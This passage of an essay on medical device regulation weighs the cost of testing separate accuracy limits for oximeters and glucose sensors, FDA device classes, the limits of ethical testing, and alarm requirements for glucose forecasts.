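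An obvious objection to separate limits for every range and patient group is the cost of testing them. The draft oximeter guidance raises the recommended number of participants from 10 to 150, and separate limits would require still larger studies. Small companies might abandon useful devices, and patients would wait longer for the rest, which can harm them if they have no alarm or a worse one in the meantime.

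The glucose sensor regulation partly answers this objection. By law, a new type of device starts in the FDA's strictest class, which requires full premarket approval. The FDA put these sensors in a lower class because it judged that the accuracy limits and other controls made them reasonably safe. Later manufacturers could use a less burdensome route by showing that their sensors were equivalent to an existing one. Clear limits can therefore speed up approval, at least for devices that are easy to test.

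Researchers can briefly lower a volunteer's glucose or oxygen, but they can't ethically induce the most dangerous levels. Testing against a strict limit at those levels would depend on naturally occurring cases, which could take years to collect. Regulators could instead allow a device onto the market and require the manufacturer to collect these cases afterwards. The first patients would then bear more of the risk, and the device's alarm would prompt treatment that prevents some of the events needed to test it.

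When a limit is tested on few cases, more devices also pass or fail by chance, as the 18 oximeters with changeable results illustrate. Requiring a confidence bound, as the glucose sensor regulation does, protects patients from devices that pass by chance, but a good device can then fail because the study was too small.

Regulators also could not apply the sensor limits to forecasts without changes, because a forecast depends on meals and exercise that have not happened yet. Even the best forecast shrinks toward the mean, so it would often fail a limit on the average error among true lows. A better requirement for a low-glucose alarm would set a minimum sensitivity and a maximum number of false alarms per day, both measured at the threshold that patients will use.
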